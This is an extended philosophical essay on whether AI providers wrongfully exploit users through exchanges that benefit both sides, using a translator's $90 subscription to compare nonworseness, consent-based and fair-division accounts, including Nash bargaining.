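# Can an AI exploit users even in exchanges that leave them better off?

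## How an exchange can benefit both sides and still be called exploitation

Exploiting a person, in the moral sense, means taking advantage of them in a way that wrongs them. The word also has an innocent use, as when a chess player exploits a gap in an opponent's defence. Philosophers have long debated the wrongful kind. Aristotle asked what makes an exchange just, Aquinas asked whether someone may sell a thing for more than it is worth, and Marx held that capitalists exploit the workers they employ. More recent disputes concern sweatshops, price gouging after disasters and organ sales, and critics of digital platforms now accuse technology companies of exploitation. The charge is hard to assess because the supposed victims often choose the exchange and gain from it.

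Suppose a freelance translator pays $90 a month for an AI assistant that drafts and checks her texts. The help is worth $100 a month to her, so she is $10 a month better off than she would be without it. The provider (the company that builds or runs the system) spends $10 a month serving her, so it comes out $80 ahead. She knows the price, nobody has lied to her, and she can cancel whenever she likes, so it is hard to say what she could complain about.

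She can't say the subscription has made her worse off. She might say the provider could have charged $40 and still done well, or that it set the price so high because it knew how badly she needed the tool. Both complaints compare her position with something other than having no assistant.

She would naturally complain that "the AI" exploits her. Here "the AI" means the system together with its provider, at least until we ask which of them, if either, is exploiting her.

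### Harmful and mutually beneficial exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) distinguishes harmful exploitation from mutually beneficial exploitation. In harmful exploitation, such as coercive sex trafficking, the victim ends up with less than she had before and less than she had a right to. Mutually beneficial exploitation leaves both parties better off than if they had made no deal. If the translator's subscription is exploitation at all, it is the mutually beneficial kind.

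Philosophers have given far more attention to mutually beneficial exploitation than to harmful exploitation, because the harmful kind needs little explaining. It injures someone, usually with the help of force or fraud, and any one of these is enough to condemn the act. A mutually beneficial deal made without force or fraud lacks these usual grounds for an accusation. The translator agreed to the deal and gains from it, and we can suppose that the provider had no duty to sell her anything. If it had never offered the assistant, she would be $10 a month poorer and would have no grievance. Some philosophers infer that a deal like hers cannot be morally worse than no deal. This is called the nonworseness claim, and most specialists on exploitation doubt it.

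Alan Wertheimer and Matt Zwolinski argue in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* that keeping the word "exploitation" for cases of harm would change nothing, because people would still have to ask whether some deals that benefit both sides are wrong, and why.

Whether an exchange benefits someone depends on all its effects on them taken together. Almost every good bargain includes something we would rather avoid. A woman who sells a book for $100 loses the book, but if it meant little to her, nobody thinks the sale harmed her. The translator gives up a fee, another user gives up minutes to advertisements, and a third gives up privacy. The exchange still benefits each of them if the service is worth more to them than everything they give up for it. Sometimes it isn't, because a company lied about what it was selling or the user misjudged what she was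 buying. Those cases raise a separate question about harm and its remedy, which is outside the subject of this report.

### Surplus and the two baselines

Economists measure the gain from an exchange by comparing the price with each party's *reservation price*, which is the least a seller would accept or the most a buyer would pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a used television that the seller would sell for as little as $50 and the buyer would buy for as much as $100. If they agree on $75, the seller gets $25 more than his minimum and the buyer pays $25 less than her maximum, so each gains $25. The *surplus*, which is the total gain to both parties, is $50.

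The television in the example has no worth apart from what it is worth to the buyer and the seller, so it makes no sense to object that the buyer paid more than it was "really" worth. They trade because they value it differently, and each can correctly believe that they got more than they gave up.

Any price strictly between $50 and $100 leaves both the buyer and the seller better off than no sale. Within that range, the price affects how the surplus is divided but not its size. At $95, the seller would gain $45 and the buyer $5. The translator and her provider have reservation prices of $100 and $10, so their surplus is $90, and a fee of $90 gives the provider eight-ninths of it. Rules for dividing a surplus disagree about whether such a lopsided split is unfair in itself.

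To say that someone has gained or lost is to compare how she fares with how she would have fared otherwise, and there is more than one "otherwise". The *no-deal baseline* is how a person would fare if the exchange did not happen. The *fair-deal baseline* is how she would fare if the exchange happened on fair terms. (A third comparison, with how she would fare if the other party did everything it owes her, matters mainly in arguments about coercion.)

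A person can be above the no-deal baseline but below the fair-deal baseline. In an example from Wertheimer and Zwolinski, a hardware store owner raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after an unexpected blizzard. Suppose a shovel is worth $50 to one customer and the fair price is $15. At $30, she is $20 better off than she would be without a shovel, but $15 worse off than she would be at the fair price. If we also suppose, for illustration, that a fair fee for the translator's assistant is $40, the two buyers compare as follows.

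| | Gain with no deal | Gain at the fair price | Gain at the actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovel buyer | $0 | $35 | $20 |
| Translator | $0 | $60 | $10 |

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that a person in this position has suffered no wrongful loss and "can himself have no grievance". The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry responds by comparing the blizzard case with one in which two patients need a transfusion and the only blood available suits one of them. Giving it to that patient leaves the other no worse off, since no feasible arrangement would have helped him. In the blizzard case, the owner could have sold the shovel for $15. Compared with that sale, charging $30 leaves the customer worse off, even though she still prefers the shovel to her money.

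On this reply, the complaint depends on whether better terms were possible. Serving the translator costs $10 a month, but the provider also had to build the system, and perhaps several others that failed. If it could not cover those costs at $40, the fair fee is probably higher than $40 and she has less to complain about. The shovel case is easy because yesterday's price is an obvious standard. A new kind of service has no such price, so finding the fair-deal baseline requires a theory of fairness.

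### What users gain and what they give

The no-deal baseline is easier to study, and there is some evidence about how AI users fare against it. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 2,000 American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month in return for a sum that varied at random between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50 and the median user about $11.40. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year in *consumer surplus*, the gain that buyers keep after subtracting what they pay. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts it at $183 billion by July 2026.

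For comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for the main providers' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. The two figures cover slightly different years, but the difference between them is large enough to suggest that users as a group keep most of the gain. The translator is in the opposite position, which is a reason not to treat her as typical.

The estimate has weaknesses, some of which its authors point out. What people say they would accept in an online survey may differ from what they would actually accept. The true average may also be higher, because 12% of respondents turned down even $500. The average is well above the median because a minority of users accounts for much of the total, while half would go without AI tools for a month for the price of a cheap lunch. The survey also asked about losing every AI tool at once. Someone who leaves one provider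 can usually switch to another, so her gain from using that provider is likely to be smaller than these figures imply.

More importantly for the charge of exploitation, the survey only measures how users fare compared with having no deal. The average gain could be large even if some users give up nearly as much as the service is worth to them, or if the terms are less than fair to every user.

Only a quarter of the respondents had a paid subscription. Users who don't pay may still give the provider something of value, most obviously their attention and their data. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year in August. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there, and the company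 was extending the scheme to 89 countries. More than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

Under this arrangement, users seem to trade their attention for use of the service. When the advertisements first appeared in the United States, The Decoder reported that users of the free version could switch them off, but got fewer messages a day if they did. The trade also involves users' data, because the advertisements they see depend on the topic of the conversation and on their earlier chats. OpenAI states that it does not sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers, who receive only aggregate figures on how their advertisements perform. By that account, OpenAI keeps the data and uses it to make users' attention more valuable.

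Surplus and baselines apply to these exchanges as much as to a subscription, though they are harder to calculate. A user who gives attention and data has no record of it comparable to the bank statement that shows the translator's fee.

### Unfair process, unfair terms and the right to intervene

*Procedural unfairness* is a defect in how the parties reached their terms, such as deception, while *substantive unfairness* is a defect in the terms themselves, however the parties reached them. A dealer who winds a car's odometer back from 90,000 miles to 50,000 before selling it deceives the buyer, which is procedurally unfair. The owner of the hardware store hid nothing, so if selling the shovel for $30 is unfair, it is because of the price.

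Procedural unfairness does not always leave the victim worse off. Suppose the provider told the translator that everyone pays $90, when most customers pay $40. She would have good reason to feel cheated, but she would still be $10 a month better off than with no assistant. This deception would count as mutually beneficial exploitation, whereas a fraud that left her worse off would not. If the provider openly charged everyone $90, she could object only to the terms.

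Most accounts of exploitation locate the wrong in the terms of the exchange. On the standard view, as Ferguson (2024) summarises it in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, the exploiter takes a larger share of the benefits than he should, and the other party has a claim to something better unless some other consideration defeats that claim. Ferguson thinks valid consent does defeat it. A minority of philosophers locate the wrong in disrespect or domination instead.

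Even if the translator's complaint is sound, it does not follow that anyone should stop the sale. Wertheimer (*Exploitation*, 1996) separates an exchange's *moral weight*, which is how wrong it is, from its *moral force*, which is the reasons for action it gives the parties or society, including whether others may step in. An exchange can be wrong without justifying a ban, because a ban may hurt the person it is supposed to protect. If the state cannot make the provider sell to the translator, it seems odd for it to forbid a sale that both of them want, and forbidding it would immediately cost her $10 a month.

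Whether this is right depends partly on how the seller would respond. If the price were capped at $40, a provider with no competitors might sell at $40, since it would still earn $30 a month from the translator. She would then keep the assistant on terms closer to the fair-deal baseline. Where competition has already pushed prices close to costs, a cap is more likely to drive sellers away. Intervention might also help a user who knows that a deal is better than nothing but not that better deals exist. Another option, which the philosopher Allen Wood points to, is to leave the exchange alone and give the vulnerable party resources, so that she no longer needs to accept bad terms. A decent free assistant would do much the same for the translator, who would then have no reason to pay $90.

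## The case that consent and mutual benefit leave no wrong

The translator understood her subscription when she bought it, and she gains $10 a month from it. Some philosophers think this is enough to clear the provider of wrongdoing. They have two separate arguments, one from her benefit and one from her consent, so a critic who defeats one still has to answer the other.

### The nonworseness argument

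The argument from benefit has four premises.

1. The provider does no wrong if it declines to sell the translator an assistant.
2. Selling her one for $90 leaves her better off than selling her nothing. She agrees to the sale, and it makes nobody worse off.
3. If a deal benefits both parties, has their consent and harms nobody else, making it is morally better than making no deal.
4. An act that is morally better than a permissible act is itself permissible.

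If all four are true, the provider may sell her the assistant for $90. The argument applies equally to a fee of $99.99, which would leave her one cent better off.

The first premise seems true of most AI services. A company that considers building a drafting assistant but decides not to does no wrong to translators, though a provider that has already promised a translator a year's access is in a different position. The third premise draws on the same concern that prompts the complaint. People object to the $90 fee because they care how the translator fares, and Berkey points out in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?* that this concern also counts against any view on which doing nothing for her would have been better. The fourth premise is plausible because it seems strange to forbid the better of two acts while allowing the worse.

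Wertheimer named the nonworseness claim. He imagined someone accused of unfair dealing who replies that he had a right to refuse, that the other party gained, and that therefore "it can't be seriously wrong for me to engage in an unfair transaction". Faraci (2019) notes in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* that Wertheimer did not accept this defence himself.

Zwolinski has been much friendlier to it, and Faraci traces how his position hardened. In a 2007 paper on sweatshops, Zwolinski argued mainly that outsiders should not deprive workers of jobs they want. He also challenged critics to explain why an employer who helps the poor a little should have duties that people who do nothing for them don't have. A year later, writing about price gouging, he called such duties unfair because they burden someone who is already doing more than morality requires. By 2012, he and the economist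 Benjamin Powell were arguing that even if dealing with someone creates new duties, that person can waive them.

The argument conflicts with the ordinary belief that it is wrong to deal unfairly. If $90 is an unfair price and charging it is wrong, at least one of the four premises must be false. Ferguson calls this conflict the paradox of exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Bailey and Malmqvist among the sceptics. People who reject the argument's conclusion disagree about where it goes wrong.

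### Denying that the provider may refuse

Someone who accepts that an unfair deal is no worse than no deal can still condemn the deal if they also condemn refusing to deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an inflationary account of the wrongness of not dealing. On this account, price gougers are as blameworthy as we thought, and people who stay home and do nothing for disaster victims are more blameworthy than we thought.

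Horton (2019) takes this route in *The Exploitation Problem*. Muñoz describes Horton's central case in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*. Bob, a stranger, needs $1,000 for an operation that will save his sight. You offer him the money on condition that he works in your sweatshop 16 hours a day for 100 days in a row. Bob would gladly accept. Making the offer seems wrong, yet leaving him to go blind seems no better.

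Horton answers that ignoring Bob would also be wrong, because you have a third option. Bob's labour is worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could shorten his hours and improve his conditions until you only broke even. You would then be no worse off than if you had kept your money. Horton holds that it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm if you can do so without making anyone worse off or violating any other moral constraint. If so, exploiting Bob and ignoring him are both wrong, which resolves the paradox.

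This answer fits Bob's case better than the translator's. Her provider would break even at $10 a month, but without the assistant she would lose only a convenience worth $100 a month to her, which is hardly a significant harm compared with blindness. Horton's principle would apply more strongly to a user who had no doctor within reach and relied on the system for medical advice.

Muñoz objects that breaking even may not be an option. In his example, your only options are to keep the $1,000, give it away or exploit Bob. Giving it away is costly, so Horton's principle does not require it, and the original puzzle returns. Muñoz thinks many real exploiters are in this position. He mentions Hong Kong, where many foreign domestic workers work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave if they quit and cannot find another employer within two weeks. The government probably does not know which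 improvements to this scheme would cost it nothing. An AI provider that must charge all its customers the same price has a similar difficulty, since a $10 fee would cover the cost of serving the translator but never the cost of building the system.

Horton could reply that exploitation is not wrong when every alternative requires some sacrifice. But someone who profits from Bob's desperation in the three-option case is still taking advantage of him, and Muñoz sees no obvious reason to excuse that.

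Berkey has a different reason for denying that some firms are free to refuse a deal. He argues that companies which benefit from global injustice owe something to the people it disadvantages, so a sweatshop owner who offers a bad job may be giving workers only part of what he owes them. This argument could apply to AI companies that hire poor workers, but it gives little support to a complaint by a translator who earns a decent living. A general duty to enter every mutually beneficial deal would be absurdly demanding, because the provider would wrong every person it could profitably serve but didn't.

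### A duty to be fair that begins with the deal

The more popular reply is that the provider has no duty to sell the translator anything, but if it does sell to her, the terms must be fair. Philosophers call this a conditional duty.

Zwolinski finds such duties puzzling because it is hard to see how giving someone a little help could be worse than giving none. Faraci concedes that some conditional duties would be bizarre, such as a rule that you need not give to charity, but must give a tenth of your income if you give anything. The only value behind that rule is the good the money does, and it makes no sense that you would have to give more because you had already acted on that value.

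He argues that fair dealing is different because it involves a second value, fairness. The translator and the provider together create a surplus of $90 a month, which did not exist before their deal, and fairness bears on how they divide it. The complaint against the provider is that it kept $80 of a gain the translator helped to produce, not that it helped her too little.

Faraci shows that this position is consistent by building a small moral theory from three rules. Benefiting people is good but optional. It is wrong to divide a benefit unfairly when you could permissibly divide it fairly. It is also wrong to force people to do what they are free not to do. Under these rules the provider may refuse to sell, but it may not charge $90 when it could charge $40. An outsider who can stop the sale but cannot make it fair should leave it alone, because no fair division is open to them. A deal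 can therefore be wrong even if nobody else should prevent it. Faraci thinks the nonworseness claim has looked better than it is because people confuse whether a deal is wrong with whether others should prevent it.

He also finds that "morally worse" in the third and fourth premises is ambiguous, since it can describe results or acts. The third premise is plausible if it is about results, because the translator and the provider are both better off when she has her assistant. But a better result doesn't always make an act permissible. If a surgeon killed one patient and used the organs to save five others, more people would survive, but most people think the surgeon would act wrongly. If "morally worse" means "more wrong", the fourth premise is hard to deny, but the third assumes that unfairness cannot make the sale wrong.

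Ferguson once objected that a principle which forbids what it is meant to promote is inconsistent. Faraci replies that this assumes only results matter. Acting fairly may matter in its own right, and someone who believes this isn't trying to maximise fairness in the world. Ferguson and Sebastian Köhler have since defended the principle that permissible acts are always morally better than wrong ones. Faraci responds that some of the apparent counterexamples do not conflict with this principle, but that others do, as we should expect wherever an act goes beyond the call of duty.

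Muñoz argues against the same principle with a rescue case of Horton's. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can hold open a small gap and save one, or a bigger gap and save both, and either way you will lose both arms. You may keep your arms and save neither child, but it would be wrong to lose your arms and save only one, even though that is better than saving nobody. Muñoz explains this by distinguishing the reasons in favour of an act from a *prerogative*, which is a right not to make a sacrifice. The prerogative makes it permissible to keep your arms without making it any better to do so, and it does not justify saving only one child when saving both would require no greater sacrifice.

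Muñoz believes the same explanation covers exploitation. It doesn't exactly fit the translator's case, because the fair price would cost her provider $50 a month more than the unfair one. Anyone who applies the explanation to her case has to add that a right to stay out of the deal doesn't include a right to that $50.

Claims that such exchanges are exploitative also face a difficulty about who can complain. Berkey imagines a man with a single dose of a drug, which he bought for $10, and ten people who will die without it. He sells it to one of them for 90% of her income for life. If the wrong lies entirely in the terms of that bargain, he exploits only the woman who survives, and the nine who die have no complaint about exploitation. That seems backwards, since any of them would gladly have changed places with her.

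Berkey finds the same pattern in a factory that receives 10,000 applications for 500 exploitative jobs. The 9,500 people it turns away are worse off than those it hires, and their availability probably helps the factory keep wages low. He still treats the firm's duty as conditional, but proposes that it begins when the firm decides to hire some members of a group, and that the firm then owes it to every member.

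Suppose a second translator would happily pay $90 for the assistant but lives in a country where the provider doesn't sell it. On the usual view, the first translator has a complaint and the second, who is worse off, has none. Under Berkey's version, both could have a complaint if they belong to the same group of willing customers. Very many people who have never dealt with the company would also have one, and it isn't obvious where the group ends.

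Even so, a conditional duty seems the most promising way out of the paradox. We accept other duties of this kind. If a friend promises to pay half your rent and then pays a quarter, he has wronged you, although he has done more for you than people who promised nothing. But your friend chose his obligation, while the provider never agreed to charge a fair price. A defender of the duty still has to explain what makes a price fair and why a seller should be bound by it.

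### Ranking fairness below benefit

Before he turned to consent, Ferguson proposed a narrower repair that keeps the first and fourth premises and weakens the third. He suggested that if any mutually beneficial deal is possible, at least one such deal must be morally better than no deal. This claim, which he called *weak nonworseness*, does not imply that every mutually beneficial deal is better than none. We can therefore rank the provider's options from best to worst as follows: a sale at $40, no sale, a sale at $90. Both permissible options then rank above the wrong one, which removes the contradiction.

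On this proposal, benefit takes priority over fairness, because no standard of fairness may rule out every deal that would help. Suppose a theory set the fair monthly fee for the assistant at $5. The provider spends $10 a month serving the translator, so it would refuse to sell at that price, and she would have to do without. Ferguson would reject the theory because he thinks the fair price must lie between the two reservation prices, here $10 and $100, unless one party already owes the other the thing for sale. A thief who offers to sell you back your own car, for example, should return it for nothing. It follows that the only thing that makes the provider's conduct worse than that of a company that ignores the translator is that the provider could have offered her better terms and didn't.

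The ranking awkwardly implies that if the provider will not charge $40, cancelling the translator's subscription is morally better than continuing it at $90, even though she would beg the provider not to cancel. Faraci's distinction avoids this implication, since he can say that the sale at $90 has the better result but is still wrong.

Faraci also offers a version for people who do think that only results matter. In it, how much fairness counts depends on the available options. The provider can secure both benefit and fairness by charging $40, so fairness takes priority in judging what it does. An outsider who can only allow or stop the sale has to choose between benefit and fairness, and in that case benefit takes priority. Faraci admits that he designed this weighting to get the answer he wanted. The weighting shows that the position is coherent, but it gives no independent reason to believe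 it.

### Consent as a waiver

Ferguson's argument from consent does not need the nonworseness claim. Ferguson grants the critics that unfair terms are *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong unless something else cancels or outweighs the wrong. The translator therefore has a claim to a $40 fee, but people can give up their claims. Consent turns theft into borrowing and an assault into a boxing match, and Ferguson thinks it can also remove the wrong in an unfair price, so the provider does not wrong the translator if her consent is valid.

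Ferguson calls this exploitation's grounding problem. If the victim's consent can cancel the unfairness of how the gains are divided, that unfairness cannot be enough to ground the wrong, contrary to the standard view. Wrongful exploitation also requires something that invalidates the consent, such as fraud or coercion. On his view, if the provider had lied to the translator about what other customers pay, the lie would be the main wrong. It would also restore the unfairness, because she still has any claim that she gave up under a false impression.

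Ferguson's argument is narrower than Robert Nozick's defence of "capitalist acts between consenting adults". He claims only that someone who validly agrees to a deal that is unfair to her has no complaint about the unfairness. He allows that the exchange may still be wrong because of its effects on other people.

A critic might answer that people cannot waive certain claims. Many people think nobody can sell herself into slavery, however freely she signs the contract. Ferguson asks whether either of the main theories of rights would support a similar limit on unfair deals.

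According to the *will theory*, having a right means controlling another person's duty, including being able to release them from it. H. L. A. Hart described the holder of a right as a small-scale sovereign. On this theory, if the translator could not waive her claim to a fair price, that claim would not be a right.

The *interest theory*, which says that rights protect people's interests, is more favorable to the critic. Its defenders point to minimum-wage laws, which can give workers a right they cannot sign away. Ferguson replies that the unfair $90 deal serves the translator's interests less well than a fair deal would, but better than a refusal. If her interests are strong enough to give her an unwaivable right against the $90 deal, he argues, they should also give her a right against a refusal. Yet almost everyone agrees that the provider may refuse. Ferguson acknowledges that this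 reply relies on the thought behind the nonworseness claim, so the two arguments are not entirely separate.

The reply is weaker than it looks because it addresses deals one at a time. The translator may have an interest in being unable to waive her claim. If the provider knew that she could not validly agree to pay more than $40, the limit would act like a price cap, and a provider with no competitors would probably sell at $40 rather than lose her. Minimum-wage laws work this way when employers keep hiring. Ferguson could answer that a moral claim, unlike a law, only affects the price if sellers respect it, and that some sellers would leave. But then whether she has that interest depends on the market, and he needs a reason to think that the interest theory never supports an unwaivable claim to fair terms.

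### Cigarettes and watches

Ferguson also argues from purchases that harm the buyer. Cigarettes, lottery tickets and risky investments leave many buyers worse off, but we think buyers who validly consent have waived any complaint about the harm. It would be odd, then, if consenting buyers could not also waive a complaint about an unfair price when the purchase benefits them.

This comparison does not establish his conclusion. A smoker who gives up any complaint about lung disease has not obviously given up a complaint about paying ten times the usual price for the packet. The two complaints are separate, and waiving the more serious one does not mean waiving the other.

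The comparison with gifts is better. Ferguson had an old smartwatch that would have fetched about $75 on eBay. He thought of selling it to a neighbour for $20, but gave it to her instead. If $75 was the fair price, he was free to ask for that much or for nothing. It would be strange if his consent were valid at $75 and at $0 but not at an unfair price in between, such as $20.

Critics can use a distinction drawn by the philosopher Hillel Steiner. Someone who sells a watch to a neighbour for $20 as a favour is trying to be generous and would turn down a higher offer, whereas someone who sells it on the same terms in an unfair deal has no such aim and would gladly have taken more.

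Ferguson replies that the seller decides whether the sale is a favour, so his decision can already make an unfair price acceptable. Ferguson adds that if the seller may give up money for his neighbour's sake, it is unclear why he may not accept a bad price for his own sake. Ferguson also points out that the buyer often cannot know what the seller would have accepted, so whether she wrongs him would depend on luck.

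These answers work well against someone who relies on motives alone, but they do less to remove another difference between the two sellers. Ferguson could have had $75 for his watch and chose not to take it, while the translator has never had the chance to pay $40. Faraci made a similar point against Powell and Zwolinski five years before Ferguson's paper. If I owe you $100 and offer you $50, and you take it because you have no way to get the rest, you have not released me from the other $50.

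Ferguson could reply that a debt is a special case. The debtor has to pay whether or not you make a new agreement, so he is threatening to withhold what is already yours, and such a threat can invalidate consent. The provider owes the translator nothing until they make a deal, and it does her no wrong by saying "$90 or nothing". The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument from consent depend heavily on the provider's freedom to refuse. If a conditional duty of fairness limits what the provider may demand once it decides to sell, the translator's case looks more like the debt.

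Other writers think exploitation can be wrong even when consent is valid. Zwolinski (2018), in *Exploitation and Consent*, argues that exploitation need not involve any defect in consent, and that coercion or ignorance doesn't necessarily make an interaction exploitative. Mikhail Valdman, in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009), also denies that familiar wrongs such as coercion, or the failure to rescue someone in distress, can fully explain what is wrong with exploitation. If they are right, Ferguson is mistaken to treat one kind of wrongful exploitation as the only kind.

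### A user who knows that the deal is lopsided

Suppose the translator knows that serving her costs $10 a month and thinks $40 would be a fair price. Nobody is rushing or threatening her, and she pays the $90 anyway. Ferguson describes a similar case, in which a tenured academic takes a second job at an unfairly low wage to pay for her photography. Her salary covers her needs, and she understands the offer. She may accept it because she could find no better job or because she dislikes haggling. Ferguson cannot see how the uneven split makes her choice any less her own, so he concludes that her employer does not wrong her.

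He has to say the same about the translator, who can call the provider greedy, ask for a discount or warn her colleagues, but has no claim to an apology or refund. Berkey reports that Malmqvist and András Szigeti hold the opposite view, that an exploiter must make the victim as well off as fair terms would have. For the translator, that would mean $50 for every month she has subscribed. Justice Everywhere's *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* also says that an exploiter cannot dismiss the victim's claim by pointing out that she benefited and consented.

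Ferguson's view may apply to fewer users than it first appears. He allows that consent can come in degrees, and prefers the view that it cancels the wrong of unfair terms only above some threshold. Many people also agree to terms they have not considered. Stone (2025) observes that sellers are unlikely to face market pressure over standard terms that consumers do not focus on, and have every incentive to write them in their own interest. The translator knows her monthly fee, but she may never have looked at the clause on what the provider can do with her texts.

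When a person knows the terms and has passed up better ones, it is hard to disagree with Ferguson. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published a discussion of a man who sells his belongings cheaply before moving abroad. He knows he could have got more, and it seems wrong to say the buyer exploits him. If a rival sold an equally good assistant for $40 and the translator stayed with her provider out of loyalty, we would probably say the same of her.

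But she may have no rival provider to turn to. Ferguson must then treat her agreement just like the loyal customer's, on the ground that the provider never had to make her an offer. He must do so even if she pays $99.99 a month knowing that the provider could charge $40 and that it has worked out, almost to the cent, how much she needs the tool.

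## The case that the wrong is an unfair division of the gains

At $99.99 a month, the translator would gain one cent from her assistant and the provider would gain $89.99. Most philosophers who think she has a complaint would point to that division. Berkey's *The Value of Fairness and the Wrong of Wage Exploitation* (2020) lists Wertheimer and eight others who trace the wrong of exploitation to unfairness, including Ferguson, who has since turned against the view.

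The appeal of this view is easiest to see in a case of Wertheimer's, retold in Richard's *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*. Joe's car is stuck in a snowstorm, and Jane can tow it out at some cost to herself. If she charges 50 denarii, the least she would accept for going out in the storm, she makes money from his bad luck but doesn't seem to wrong him. If she charges 100, the most he would pay, she does seem to wrong him. The storm, Joe's helplessness and his consent are the same in both versions. Jane's greed doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because Joe would have little to complain about if a greedy Jane charged 50 only because she wrongly thought he had no more on him.

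Popular opinion gives the view some support. Reiff (2013), in *Exploitation and Economic Justice in the Liberal Capitalist State*, cites a 1986 survey in which 82% of respondents thought a shop acted unfairly if it raised the price of its snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowfall. Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *What exploitation is*, asked about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate imaginary sales of mugs from 0 ("not at all" exploitative) to 100. When both sides gained equally and neither had special power, the vast majority chose "not at all". Ratings rose when one side gained more and when one side had a monopoly. When a scenario had both features, ratings rose by more than the two separate increases added together.

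*How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (Ferguson 2022), the registered plan for this survey, describes 31 scenarios that also varied luck, basic needs, disrespect and whether one side's power came from an injustice. Power from an injustice raised the ratings further, whereas bad luck and disrespect mattered much less. These answers suggest that unequal gains are only part of what people object to. However, they show how people use the word "exploitative", which may not be a good guide to what is wrong with the conduct.

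Anyone who objects to the terms of a deal needs a standard of fair terms, and philosophers have proposed at least five. This section compares them using the example of a student who would pay up to $100 a month for an AI tutor. The provider spends $10 a month supplying her and charges $90, so she gains $10 and the provider gains $80. These figures are the same as the translator's, but the student example makes it easier to ask how badly she needs the service and why she has nowhere else to go.

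### Equal shares

The idea that a fair exchange is an equal one goes back at least to Aristotle. He thought the things exchanged should be proportional in value, but left it unclear how many pairs of shoes are proportional to a house. Nineteenth-century writers such as Josiah Warren and Stephen Pearl Andrews wanted people to exchange equal amounts of labour, but an hour of skilled work is hard to compare with an hour of unskilled work. The parties also cannot exchange things of equal value, since they trade only because they value the things differently.

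The two parties can still share the surplus equally. Sollars and Englander (2018) apply this standard to sweatshops, in a discussion that Kuyumcuoğlu (2023) examines in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge in Sweatshop Labor*. Under this standard, the fair price is halfway between the two reservation prices, which for the tutor is $55. The student and the provider would then gain $45 each, so at $90 the provider takes $35 more than its share. The same rule implies that a company that makes huge profits from its workers owes them more than a small firm that barely covers wages owes its own workers. Sollars and Englander say they chose an equal split mainly because it is easy to explain.

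The case of a hiker lost in the desert is a serious problem for the view that a fair exchange splits the gains equally. She will die without water, and someone offers her a bottle for $1,000. Suppose she values her life at $1 million and the bottle is worth almost nothing to the seller. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's calculation, the sale creates a surplus of about $1 million and the hiker keeps 99.9% of it. The seller still seems to exploit her. If equal shares were the right standard, she would be exploiting him, and a fair price would be about $500,000.

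Capping what the hiker is willing to pay at her savings, rather than $1 million, doesn't remove the difficulty. If she has $20,000, the rule still sets the price of a bottle of water at $10,000. A better defense of the rule is that the seller has a duty to rescue her, so he is demanding payment for something he already owes. That may well be true, but the difficulty also arises where nobody has a duty to rescue anyone. Suppose a second student will lose a well-paid job if she fails her exam, so the tutor is worth $5,000 a month to her. The provider doesn't owe her a tutor, yet equal shares puts her fair price at $2,505 and implies that she is taking advantage of the company if she pays $90.

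So a standard that seems to favour the weaker party can require people to pay more the more they need something. It would also make the fair price differ from one buyer to the next. If users as a group already keep most of the gain from AI tools, as the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests, the standard would imply that they are getting too much.

We might try to equalise satisfaction instead of dollars. Reiff objects that this requires measuring two people's gains on a single scale, which most people think is impossible. Even if we could, the gains would seldom be equal, so the rule would prohibit nearly all exchanges.

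### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a different way to divide a surplus. We work out how much each side would gain from a deal compared with no deal, multiply the two gains, and choose the terms that make the product largest. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to each side (economists say that utility is linear in money), applying this method to the tutor gives these results.

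| Price | Student's gain | Provider's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $10 | $80 | 800 |
| $75 | $25 | $65 | 1,625 |
| $55 | $45 | $45 | 2,025 |
| $35 | $65 | $25 | 1,625 |
| $20 | $80 | $10 | 800 |

At a price of *p* dollars, the product is (100 − *p*)(*p* − 10). The two factors always add up to 90, so their product is largest when they are equal, at *p* = 55.

Nash argued that only this rule meets four conditions. First, the parties leave no gain unclaimed that would help one without hurting the other. Second, the result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's utility. Third, parties in identical positions get identical shares. Fourth, removing an option the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the result. The philosopher Brian Barry defended the rule by arguing that if two people hired an arbitrator, each would reject anyone likely to give them less than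 they could get by bargaining directly, so an arbitrator both accepted would have to come close to Nash's solution.

Equal shares and Nash's solution can differ when the student could use another service. Suppose a rival would leave her $40 better off. If we treat that as her position without a deal, her gain from dealing with the provider falls to 60 − *p*, and the product (60 − *p*)(*p* − 10) is largest at a price of $35. She ends up $65 better off than with no tutor, which is the $40 she could have had from the rival plus half of the $50 that choosing this provider adds.

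Some economists doubt that a rival offer improves the student's bargaining position this much. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, argue that an alternative affects the deal only if the bargainer would actually leave to take it, and their experiment supported this prediction. The student already gains $45 at a price of $55, so she has no reason to leave for a service that gives her $40. The provider could ignore her threat to leave and keep the price at $55. A rival that left her $60 better off would force the price down to $40. The $35 figure makes more sense if she already has the rival service and can keep using it during the bargaining.

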